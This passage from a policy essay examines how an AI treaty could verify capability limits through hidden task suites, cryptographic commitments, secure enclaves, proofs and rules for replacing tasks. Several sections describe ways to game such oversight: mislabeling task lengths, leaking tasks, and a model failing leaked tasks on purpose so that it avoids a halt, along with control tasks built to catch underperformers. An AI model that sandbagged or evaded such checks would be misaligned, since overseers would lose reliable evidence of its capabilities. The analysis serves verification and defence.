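A state could shift the date of the halt by mislabeling how long its tasks take, without tampering with a model. Suppose two states write ten tasks each and label all 20 as taking a working month, or 167 hours. If one state's ten actually take 40 hours each, then on the curve that fits METR's data, a model solves half the suite on average once its horizon reaches about 82 hours. The halt would come nearly four months early, assuming horizons double every 3.6 months. If the ten take 500 hours each instead, a model needs a horizon of about 289 hours, and the halt would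 come nearly three months late.

A state could also bias the suite through its choice of subject matter. If the treaty stopped each country separately, a state could fill its half of the suite with work that its rival's models had been trained on and its own had not. The rival would then have to stop first, even if the labels were honest.

### Writing and timing the tasks together

Suppose the United States and China each write 25 tasks for a shared pool of 50. American developers are most likely to have heard about the American tasks, and American officials are most likely to suspect that the Chinese tasks are rigged. The body could include tasks from both countries in every test and publish a separate score for each country's tasks. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a leak, as with public and private tasks.

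Engineers from both countries would then do the tasks to establish how long each one takes. A state that wants an early halt could tell its engineers to work slowly, so that a two-week task is labeled a one-month task, and a state that wants a late halt could send its fastest engineers. If each country made six attempts at each of 40 tasks and half succeeded, each would contribute 120 completion times. With the usual variation between people, the two countries' average times should differ by less than about a quarter in 95% of cases. A larger gap would show that the groups weren't comparable, but the body couldn't tell whether one side had worked slowly or the other had sent its fastest engineers.

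The 480 attempts would cost about $12 million in wages at $150 an hour. They would also raise the number of people who know each task from at least eight to at least 14. If each person had a 2% chance of passing the task on, about ten of the 40 tasks would leak. The organizers could isolate everyone until the test is over, as China does with the people who write its national college entrance examination, but a month-long suite would mean isolating hundreds of engineers for a month or more.

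### Fixing the tasks in advance

Once the tasks are ready, neither side should be able to change them quietly. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The author of a task joins its full text, m, to a long random string, r, and runs both through a public function that turns any file into a short code, called a hash:

c = H(r ‖ m)

The author publishes the code c and keeps the random string r and the task file m secret. Changing even a comma in the task would produce a different code, and nobody can work backward from c to the task. The random string stops a rival from checking guesses at the text against c. When the author later reveals r and m, anyone can recompute c and confirm that the task has not changed. The task file should include the scorer, the pass mark, the human times and the rules on cheating, since changing any of these could change the result.

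A commitment prevents a task from being changed later, but it doesn't show that the task is good. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which presents a Microsoft Research system for testing models on private questions, also describes a way to check quality. The benchmark's owner commits to each item separately, and an auditor picks some at random for the owner to open. If a share α of the items are good, the chance that κ opened items all look good is about α^κ. With 95% good items and 100 openings, that is 0.6%.

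A treaty suite has too few tasks to open 100 of them, but opening ten would still help. If one state had rigged ten of the 50 tasks, opening ten at random would expose at least one rigged task 92% of the time. If it had rigged only two, the chance would be 36%. The method therefore catches widespread rigging but often misses rigging of only a few tasks, which is tolerable because two rigged tasks in 50 would barely change the date of a halt.

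Engineers from both countries can time the opened tasks in public while observers watch, though opening a task makes it useless for later testing. If the engineers' times match the author's, the other side has some reason to accept the author's times for the 40 tasks that remain secret. The body could then skip most of the secret joint timing, and far fewer people would know each task.

Rajore and colleagues point out that an owner could still show the auditor a good set of tasks and use a different set in the test. To prevent this, whoever runs the test must first check each task against its published commitment.

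### Drawing the tasks

The developer being tested would publish a hash of its model before anyone chose the tasks, so that it couldn't swap in another model or train on the chosen tasks. The hash wouldn't show whether the developer had submitted its best model. To check that, inspectors would need access to the places where companies train models, which MIRI's draft agreement would give them.

The two states can then draw the tasks so that neither controls the choice. The tasks are numbered from 0 to 39, and each state picks a number in that range and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, the states reveal their numbers, add them and take the remainder after dividing by 40. If the numbers are 17 and 38, the sum is 55 and they draw task 15. The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random. A state could still wait to see the other's number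 and then refuse to reveal its own, so the treaty would need a penalty for refusing.

A random draw stops testers from picking tasks that suit or embarrass a particular model. It does nothing to reduce the average share of leaked tasks. Suppose a party has seen ten of the 40 tasks and the states draw ten. The chance that none of the ten was among those it had seen is

C(30,10) / C(40,10) = 3.5%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. On average, two and a half of the drawn tasks would be ones the party had seen. A model that could really solve 40% of the tasks, but solved every leaked one, would score 0.75 × 40% + 25%, or 55%.

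| Tasks seen, out of 40 | Chance that the draw includes none of them | Average score of a 40% model that solves every leaked task | Average score of a 60% model that fails every leaked task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 43% | 57% |
| 5 | 22% | 48% | 53% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 55% | 45% |

The last column describes a developer that uses the leak to avoid a halt. If six successes out of ten trigger a halt, a 60% model would normally be stopped 63% of the time. If ten tasks have leaked and the model fails them on purpose, that drops to 25%. If the 40% model solves its leaked tasks, its chance of being halted rises from 17% to 50%.

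Drawing only ten tasks leaves a lot to chance, as the 63% shows. The states would do better to draw 20, although that would use up the pool twice as fast.

### Hardware that neither side can read

If the developer runs the test, it sees the tasks, and if the treaty body runs it, the body gets the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Running the test in a secure enclave can avoid both problems. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret burned in by its manufacturer to sign a hash of all the software running in the enclave, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. Both parties compare the attestation with the software they agreed on, and only then send in the model and the tasks, both encrypted.

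*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest trial so far. The team ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with private questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards that no model had processed before. The evaluators didn't get the weights, and the enclave kept the questions from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a similar test. The extra computing came to less than 5%, according to Nvidia figures the team cites. A 2024 trial by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five questions.

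This is real progress, but it is still far from a treaty test. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fill at least 13 such chips, and the team has not yet extended the method to large clusters. Month-long tasks would also need a working computer inside the enclave, with files and software, for days at a time. A host state that feared a bad result could switch the enclave off, so the treaty would need a rule for how to count an interrupted run.

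The evaluation also still required trust in Google, which supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the attestation. Gemini needed some proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't inspect. Trask and colleagues had planned to let a developer hide parts of its code as long as those parts could call only approved functions that send nothing out. Rewriting Gemini to fit this rule was too much work for the project. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, knowingly accepted these limits, but a Chinese ministry probably wouldn't.

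Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. This is much more reassuring to an evaluator dealing with Google than to a government whose rival has legal power over both companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, but Nvidia denied building any.

Running a secret test on both American and Chinese chips would make the score more credible but the tasks less secure. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol that binds the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score and publishes the record in a public log. They suggest running the audit separately on different makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But they warn that a single broken enclave is enough to leak the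 secrets, and researchers keep finding ways to attack enclaves.

The cost and speed of running a model in an enclave depend heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the 167 million tokens that a month-long task might need would take nearly three years. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of running on a graphics chip, but its price table implies about 48 times for the enclave version ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). Rajore and colleagues used graphics chips with built-in enclaves, and a 7-billion-parameter model ran only about 1% slower than normal.

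Nuclear arms control has a similar problem when an inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead but the owner can't reveal the design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution. The owner presents a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, along with the object to be checked. Neutrons pass through each one onto a detector that the owner has secretly loaded with the reverse of the expected image. For example, where the genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through, the owner loads 700. If the object matches, every spot on the detector reads 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

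The inspector decides at random which loaded detector goes behind which object. An owner who loaded a detector to make a fake pass would have an even chance of being caught in each round, and less than one chance in a thousand of escaping detection for ten rounds. Researchers later demonstrated the method on simple metal objects, but no treaty has used it on real warheads.

Random selection by the suspicious side is the part of the warhead method that transfers best. If one state supplied 50 identical test machines, the other could pick some to use and others to take home and dismantle. This would expose a backdoor fitted to many of the machines if the second state's engineers could recognize one, but they might not be able to, since modern chips have billions of parts. Comparing warheads is also simpler than testing models, because it only has to show whether two objects are the same, while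 a treaty test has to measure how capable a model is.

### Cryptographic proof instead of trusted chips

A developer could also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for a range of models. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the answers and that nobody invented the score. Users can later demand a proof that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

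Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip maker, but they take an enormous amount of computing. The largest language model that South and colleagues handled had 250,000 parameters, millions of times fewer than a leading model. One proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key file, and a language model needs a proof for every token it writes. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

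Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. It also presents a lighter scheme in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values in milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system, includes a comparison in which the FlashProve system takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use.

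At FlashProve's rate, proving one 167-million-token attempt by a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 108 days on one chip. Six attempts at each of ten tasks would take 1,000 chips about a week, which a treaty body could afford. But these figures are minimums, because FlashProve used texts of only 1,024 tokens and an agent on a month-long task has to keep track of far more. In the tests in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), lengthening the text from four to 32 tokens increased proving time by about 1.8 times.

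The main obstacle, more than speed, is that the developer produces the proof and so has to see the task. South and colleagues' method can hide questions and answers from the public but not from the company running the model. Proofs would show that a result was genuine, but the developer would learn every task its model took. An agent on a long task also writes and runs programs, and South and colleagues say that proving the programs ran correctly while keeping them private would be much harder.

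Secure multiparty computation, in which two computers exchange scrambled data and neither learns the other's input, hides the tasks from the developer. Rajore and colleagues found it about 230 times slower than ordinary computing for a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 39 gigabytes of traffic per question. Their version assumes that both sides follow the agreed steps, an awkward assumption for rival states. It also assumes that everyone knows the model's general design, which companies often keep secret.

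| Method | Tested by | Largest language model | Cost | Hides tasks from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a graphics chip | Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computing | Yes |
| Enclave on ordinary processors | Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price of a graphics chip | Yes |
| Multiparty computation | Rajore and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | About 230 times slower | Yes |
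| Cryptographic proof | South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | No |

For now, enclaves are the only practical way to run a long secret test on a large model. Once the tasks are public, the other side could also ask the developer for proofs of a few randomly chosen stretches of a run.

### Controls and chemical inspectors

The treaty body also needs evidence that the test works. Along with the tasks whose unguessable requirements expose leaks, it could include control tasks that any capable model should pass. A model that fails the control tasks may be performing below its ability.

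To help check the difficulty of the tasks, the body could run a reference model on the whole pool, using its own machines. The model would have public weights and would have finished training before anyone wrote the tasks, so it can't have seen them. Suppose 20 tasks from each state remain, and the reference model solves 14 of one state's and seven of the other's. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur only about 3% of the time. A gap at least as large as 12 against eight would occur about one time in six, so the body couldn't conclude much from it.

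A reference model needs to be nearly good enough to pass the test. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve only two or three of 20 month-long tasks, so its scores would barely show a difference between the two sets. Partial credit would give the body more to compare. The body could also keep a stronger, non-public model in an enclave, but both states would then have to trust whoever supplied the model.

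The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has long used controls between states that distrust each other. Twice a year it sends laboratories samples and gives them about two weeks to identify the chemicals in them. One laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the reports. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. Only laboratories that keep doing well stay on the list that the OPCW uses for real investigations. In those investigations, at least two listed laboratories analyze the samples, with control samples mixed in.

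The OPCW tests the laboratories that analyze its samples, and an AI treaty could test its evaluators in the same way. It could send the American and Chinese institutes disguised models with known test records, including one trained to underperform, and check whether each institute reported the right result. An institute that missed the underperformer would lose its role as an evaluator. These checks would be less certain than the OPCW's, because whoever prepares a chemical sample knows exactly what is in it, while a model's time horizon is known only from earlier tests.

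A hostile government can also exploit controls. In April 2018, after the poisoning of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different agent, in the samples. The OPCW replied that a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared as a routine check, contained a chemical used to make BZ. The procedure had worked, but the public argument continued. An AI treaty body should expect someone to leak a failure on an "impossible" control task and present it as proof that the suite is broken. It could reduce the damage by publishing a commitment to the list of controls before the test.

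### Opening the used tasks

After the test, the body would reveal the text and random string for each task it used. Any government could check them against the commitments, rerun the scorer and hire its own engineers to attempt the work. This would make rigging a task riskier, because the other side would eventually read it. It would deter a state less if that state needed only a few months' delay, since engineers would need a month just to show that a month-long label is wrong.

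Disclosure also lets the losing side search for faults, and it will probably find some. When OpenAI reviewed the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, it found serious faults in more than half. If a model solves six of ten drawn tasks and its government then shows that two of the six had faulty scorers, removing those two leaves four successes out of eight, which is no longer a majority. The treaty would need a deadline for objections, an agreed definition of a fault and a rule for replacing faulty tasks with others from the secret pool. Otherwise every result could turn into a dispute over individual tasks.

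Some records might have to remain secret. A model's successful month-long attempt at an AI research task could contain methods that help other developers speed up the work the treaty is meant to slow. Governments might agree to publish the tasks and human solutions but keep the models' attempts in an enclave, where an approved program could rescore them.

### What METR asked the public to trust

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders must rely on an evaluator's word when they can't make such checks themselves. Anthropic has promised stricter safeguards once AI speeds up its research enough to achieve two years' progress in one. Its August risk report put the speedup below that level, and METR spent 11 weeks inside the company examining the claim. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys. It also interviewed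 about 15 staff. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

According to thezvi, Anthropic could redact anything it wanted from the public version of METR's roughly 100-page report in exchange for this access. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did.

The evidence still public is mainly a record of test scores, which suggests that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from an unusually large training run and puts the speedup at about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic left visible, but not METR's main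 reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and ended up convinced.

Outsiders could therefore check part of the argument, but not METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The decision was also close, as METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, against a threshold of two. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the threshold.

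In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This reason would apply even more strongly between states, where the evidence that would persuade a rival that a halt is due may also help it catch up.

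Many American readers have reasons to trust METR anyway. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and this time it found that the public August report had understated the acceleration. An official in Beijing who knows all this may still see an American organization working inside an American company and relying on evidence that the company removed.

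Better terms of access would solve only part of the problem. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. These terms make METR more independent of Anthropic, but not of the United States. METR could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its unredacted report, which would let a later reader confirm that nobody had altered it but wouldn't let anyone judge the evidence today.

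An evaluator also needs less trust when its findings go against its own country's companies. China would have little reason to doubt an American institute's announcement that an American model had passed the one-month limit, because the finding would hurt American companies. But if the institute announced that the model was still below the limit, China would want to see the tasks, the hardware and the controls. A treaty could accept findings of the first kind immediately and require the full joint procedure only for models that their own government says are still below the limit.

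## Replacing tasks as models learn to solve them

Suppose the United States and China agree on a suite of month-long tasks and trust the results. Models would keep improving, and the best ones might solve most of the suite within about a year. The treaty body would then need to introduce longer tasks without moving the limit the two governments had agreed on.

### How long a suite lasts

A suite remains useful until models' time horizons reach the longest tasks it covers well. If horizons grow at a steady rate, its lifetime is

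L = D · log₂(T / h)

Here D is the time it takes for horizons to double, T is the longest task length that the suite covers well, and h is the best current horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 16 hours and tasks of 167 hours, log₂(167/16) is 3.4, so the suite lasts about 3.6 × 3.4 ≈ 12 months.

To cover a time horizon well, a test suite needs tasks much longer than that horizon. METR's January 2026 suite has tasks of up to 30 hours but gives reliable measurements only up to 16. By the same proportion, measuring a one-month horizon reliably would require tasks of up to about 313 hours, nearly two working months.

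The formula can also be too optimistic. When METR released the January suite, the best model it had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. At four months per doubling, horizons should have taken a little over six months to reach 16 hours. Opus 4.6 covered about three-quarters of that distance within weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview covered the rest by early May, a little over three months after the suite's release. Horizons rise in jumps as companies release new models, so one strong model can use up most of a suite's life.

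If GPT-6 Astra could do a task that takes a working week in September 2026, as Faisal relays, month-long tasks started in December would be ready about when models can solve them. The table extends that schedule to longer tasks, counting from December. It allows three months for building, then a dry run and one round of timing, each as long as the task.

| Task length | Months until models reach it | Months until the tasks are ready |
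|---|---|---|
| One working month | 4.5 | 5 |
| Two months | 8 | 7 |
| Three months | 10 | 9 |
| Six months | 14 | 15 |
| One year | 17 | 27 |

Each doubling of task length adds 3.6 months to a suite's life, but it also doubles the time people need to complete the tasks. The body could stay ahead of the models with tasks of two or three months, but would fall behind with tasks of about six months. Skipping the dry run would save a year on year-long tasks, but a broken scorer might then go unnoticed until after twelve months of paid work. Longer tasks would probably also take more than three months to build.

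Faster progress would leave less time to replace tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing or data would slow progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of the speedup. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the 12-month lifetime would shrink to six months, but people would still need a month to do a month-long task.

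Examiners could use existing tasks for longer if they required a higher success rate. Marcus argues that METR's suite still has plenty of room to measure stronger models if examiners require 80% success instead of 50%. On the curve fitted to METR's data, a model that completes half of 167-hour tasks completes 80% of 33-hour tasks. A treaty could set its limit at 80% success on 33-hour tasks, which people can finish in less than a week. The body could then replace a spoiled task in about three months instead of five.

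The two limits match only while that curve keeps its shape. On OpenAI's internal research jobs, the length of job that agents complete half the time more than doubled between March and October, while the length they complete 80% of the time barely changed. If that continued, a limit set at 80% would trigger a halt much later than one set at 50%. A government that feared even one successful month-long project would object to the 80% limit.

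Tasks would go out of date more slowly during a halt, because companies would stop training stronger models. Existing models would still improve somewhat as people wrote better agent software for them, and tasks would still leak. The body would also use up tasks by publishing them after each test. Testing ten models a year on 20 fresh tasks each would require 200 new tasks a year, so it would make sense to test several models on the same set before publishing it.

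### What changed in January 2026

METR's replacement of its first suite is the best available example of renewing a task suite. METR started with 170 tasks, added 73, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. The new suite has 228 tasks, and fewer than half of them (102) are unchanged from the first.

METR then measured some of the same models again. The table shows the seven for which it published a horizon on both suites.

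| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

On the new suite, newer models' time horizons rose and older models' fell, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. The measured gap between them grew from four doublings to almost six, although neither model had changed.

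METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of changing the pool without a rigid selection rule. It considers the new suite better overall, and the evidence supports that for strong models. The top of the error range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's error range. But it calculated that range as if every task were replaced, and many stayed the same, so the shift is larger than that comparison suggests.

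Outsiders treated the revision as news about AI progress. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* said the most relevant part of the update was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster". Under a treaty, ministers would read a revision the same way, and a government that wanted an early halt would have a reason to encourage that reading.

When METR changed its tasks, it also switched to new testing software. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance. A treaty body should copy this check, though a model's horizon can change by about a third even when the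 tasks stay the same.

METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite. It left out the other 19 because companies had withdrawn some, others such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the agent software, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. To show the whole trend since 2019, METR combined the old suite's figures for the three earliest models with the new suite's figures for later models. The combined trend has the same 196-day doubling time as before. This is weak evidence that the scale stayed the same, because the earliest points come from the old suite in both versions.

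Even without a revision, a small group of tasks can change a model's measured horizon. When METR excluded the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the five public RE-Bench problems in the suite, on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

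### The March 2026 correction

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in the formula it used to fit curves to its results. The formula should have found the curve that best matched a model's successes and failures, but it also added a penalty that grew with β², the square of the curve's steepness, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

If a model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at 15 hours with β = 0.86, and at 17 hours with a flatter curve of β = 0.80. By flattening the curve, the penalty made the strongest models look better than they were, and it usually made weak models look worse. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

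A 20% cut equals about 1.2 months of progress at the recent pace, which matters little to a researcher. But if a government had halted training because a model measured 200 hours, the correction would have lowered that figure to 160, below a limit of 167, and the company could have challenged the halt in court.

METR also compared several ways of fitting the curve by leaving out families of tasks and predicting the results on them. The most accurate method used the same slope for every model. If the treaty specified this method, examiners would no longer estimate a separate slope for each model from a handful of failures, which would remove one source of dispute.

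### What this does to a fixed number

If a treaty sets a limit of 167 hours without specifying how to measure it, the limit's meaning changes with the task suite. Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 hours on the current suite, and the body replaces the suite. If the model's horizon rose by the same proportion as GPT-5's did, it would be 186 hours on the new suite. Its developer would have to stop training although the model hadn't changed.

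Some of the movement in the limit would be chance, but the way people choose new tasks can also push it in a predictable direction. One danger is picking tasks because experts think they are long. METR compared its estimates with the times people later needed and found that about 80% were within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates are often ones whose length the experts overestimated.

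Suppose a body's candidate tasks typically take 40 hours, and their true lengths vary by the same factor of 2.3 that separates one person's time from another's. If the experts are as accurate as METR's, a task they estimate at 167 hours would most likely take about 70. A suite of such tasks would trigger the halt about four and a half months early. Timing the tasks afterward would reveal the error, but by then the body might not have time to find longer ones.

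Picking tasks that current models fail creates the opposite bias. METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Such tasks are likely to be harder for models than other tasks that take humans as long, so a new suite of them would lower every model's measured time horizon and delay the halt. The body could avoid this by choosing its tasks before any model has tried them.

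METR says that different rules for timing humans, such as whom to time and how to count failures, could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and it considers consistency most important. If the treaty body changed its timing rules halfway through the treaty's life, even to improve them, the date of the halt could move by more than a month.

### Putting two suites on one scale

Suite linking uses shared tasks or shared models to convert results from one suite into the terms of another. The simplest version measures the same models on both suites and fits a line:

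log h_new = a + b · log h_old

If b is 1, the new suite only changes the unit, like converting miles to kilometers. If b is more than 1, the new suite stretches the scale and widens the gap between strong and weak models.

For the seven models in METR's table, b is about 1.26. The line converts a limit of 167 hours on the old suite into about 640 hours on the new one, or almost four working months. That figure is unreliable because the strongest of the seven models had a horizon of only about five hours, and even for that model the line predicts 7.3 hours when METR measured 5.3. A conversion is reliable only near the models used to calculate it, so a treaty with a one-month limit would need models tested on both suites with horizons of at least a few weeks. Companies may not have such models until shortly before the halt.

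Keeping tasks in common between the old and new suites improves the conversion between them more than testing additional models does. If each suite has 20 month-long tasks and they share none, chance differences in which tasks the body chose make the conversion uncertain by a factor of about 2.1, or nearly four months of progress. Testing more models barely reduces this uncertainty, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the body replaces only five tasks at a time and keeps the other 15, the factor drops to about 1.4, or two months of progress.

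Replacing tasks gradually adds an error each time, and the errors build up. After four rounds of five tasks each, the body would have replaced the whole suite, and the uncertainty would be back to a factor of 2.1. The shared tasks are also the oldest and the most likely to have leaked. Once models solve all of them, these tasks no longer help to tell strong models apart.

Researchers have built longer chains of this kind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combine many benchmarks into a single long-run scale. Their approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its standard form gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

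score = σ(a_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, the difficulties can be compared on one scale. A treaty body could add new suites to the scale in the same way, but it would still have to convert the scores into hours.

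Using an existing benchmark as a replacement suite is cheaper, but an overall score isn't enough to calculate a model's time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that errors could be large without results for at least subsets of the benchmark's tasks, because researchers can't tell how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### Reference models, frozen versions and amendments

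The treaty could require companies to keep some models permanently available for testing. METR could not re-measure several models because nobody could run them any longer. If a body stored the models' weights, agent software and testing environment, it could run a new suite on the same models years later. Models with public weights are the easiest to store. The developer of a private model would have to accept that a copy would be kept after the product is withdrawn.

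Freezing a version is simpler. METR keeps both the 2025 and 2026 versions on its results page, along with its code and raw data, so anyone can see which suite produced a figure. A treaty could define its limit as 167 hours on version 1 and let the body use later versions only with an agreed conversion. Both versions would run side by side until enough models had taken both. But freezing also preserves mistakes. If METR's March error had been part of a frozen version, the parties would have had to choose between keeping a formula they knew was wrong and changing the treaty.

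Arms-control treaties have procedures for such technical changes, but they are slow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states can change the technical annexes without renegotiating the treaty. The executive council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, any state then has 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days later. The process can therefore take about a year, which is as long as a suite of month-long tasks lasts if it is introduced when models have a 16-hour horizon. States used this procedure to list Novichok nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury, and the change took effect in June 2020.

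An AI treaty would need to authorize routine replacements in advance. Technical staff could replace a leaked or faulty task within days if the new task came from a pool that both sides had already approved. A new suite would take effect automatically if the conversion between the old and new suites passed an agreed accuracy check. Only a change to the limit would need new approval from governments.

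The body should settle the tasks, the fitting formula and the conversion method first, then run the reference models, and test new models last. If governments see how a pending revision would affect a particular company's new model, each will support or oppose the revision for that reason.

The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the current suite saturates before its replacement is ready. If a model solves all 20 tasks and the examiners can say only that its horizon is well over a month, that is still enough to trigger a halt. But if the suite can't measure horizons as long as the limit, as METR's January suite couldn't, the examiners might find only that a model's horizon is "at least 16 hours" when the limit is 167. If the treaty counts this result as below the limit, the state with the strongest models gains by delaying new tasks. If it counts the result as above the limit, that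 state has a strong incentive to help build them on time, while its rival gains by delaying. The second rule seems better because it stops training while the dispute continues, but the leading state would probably accept it only if the other had to pay for or supply half of the tasks by a fixed date.

### Faulty tasks

Every replacement brings in new mistakes. The benchmarks that AI companies use most have contained many errors, even after experts checked them. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks, are broken. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. After using its first suite for ten months, METR removed or redefined about a third of the tasks (55 of 170), mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scorer had errors or models could easily cheat.

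A common fault is a scorer that rejects correct work. If a share f of the tasks can't be passed, a model that would solve a share p of sound tasks scores (1 − f) · p. It has to be well past the limit to reach 50% overall. The table assumes a limit of one working month and the usual curve.

| Share of tasks that reject correct work | Horizon a model needs to score 50% | Delay to the halt |
|---|---|---|
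| 5% | 189 hours | 0.6 months |
| 16% | 261 hours | 2.3 months |
| 30% | 484 hours | 5.5 months |
| 42% | about 1,400 hours | 11 months |

The 16% is the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found faulty. The other high shares are worst cases, since not every error makes a task impossible, and some let wrong work pass. If 30% of the tasks accepted any answer, the halt would come 5.5 months early instead. The two kinds of fault can cancel out, but nobody should rely on that.

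Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem for a limit set at 80% success on shorter tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 70% and never reach the limit.

Faults are usually found by reviewing the tasks that models fail, which also introduces a bias. OpenAI, for example, reviewed the SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed. This kind of review can find scorers that reject good work, but it misses scorers that accept bad work, because those faults appear in problems that models pass. If a body reviewed only failures, each correction to the suite would raise every model's score. Reviewers should therefore check equal shares of the tasks that the reference models passed and failed, before a new model takes the test.

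More human attempts may not show whether a task is broken, because a task that several people fail may just be hard. Someone has to read the attempts to decide, which is slow for month-long work.

### Can AI write the replacements?

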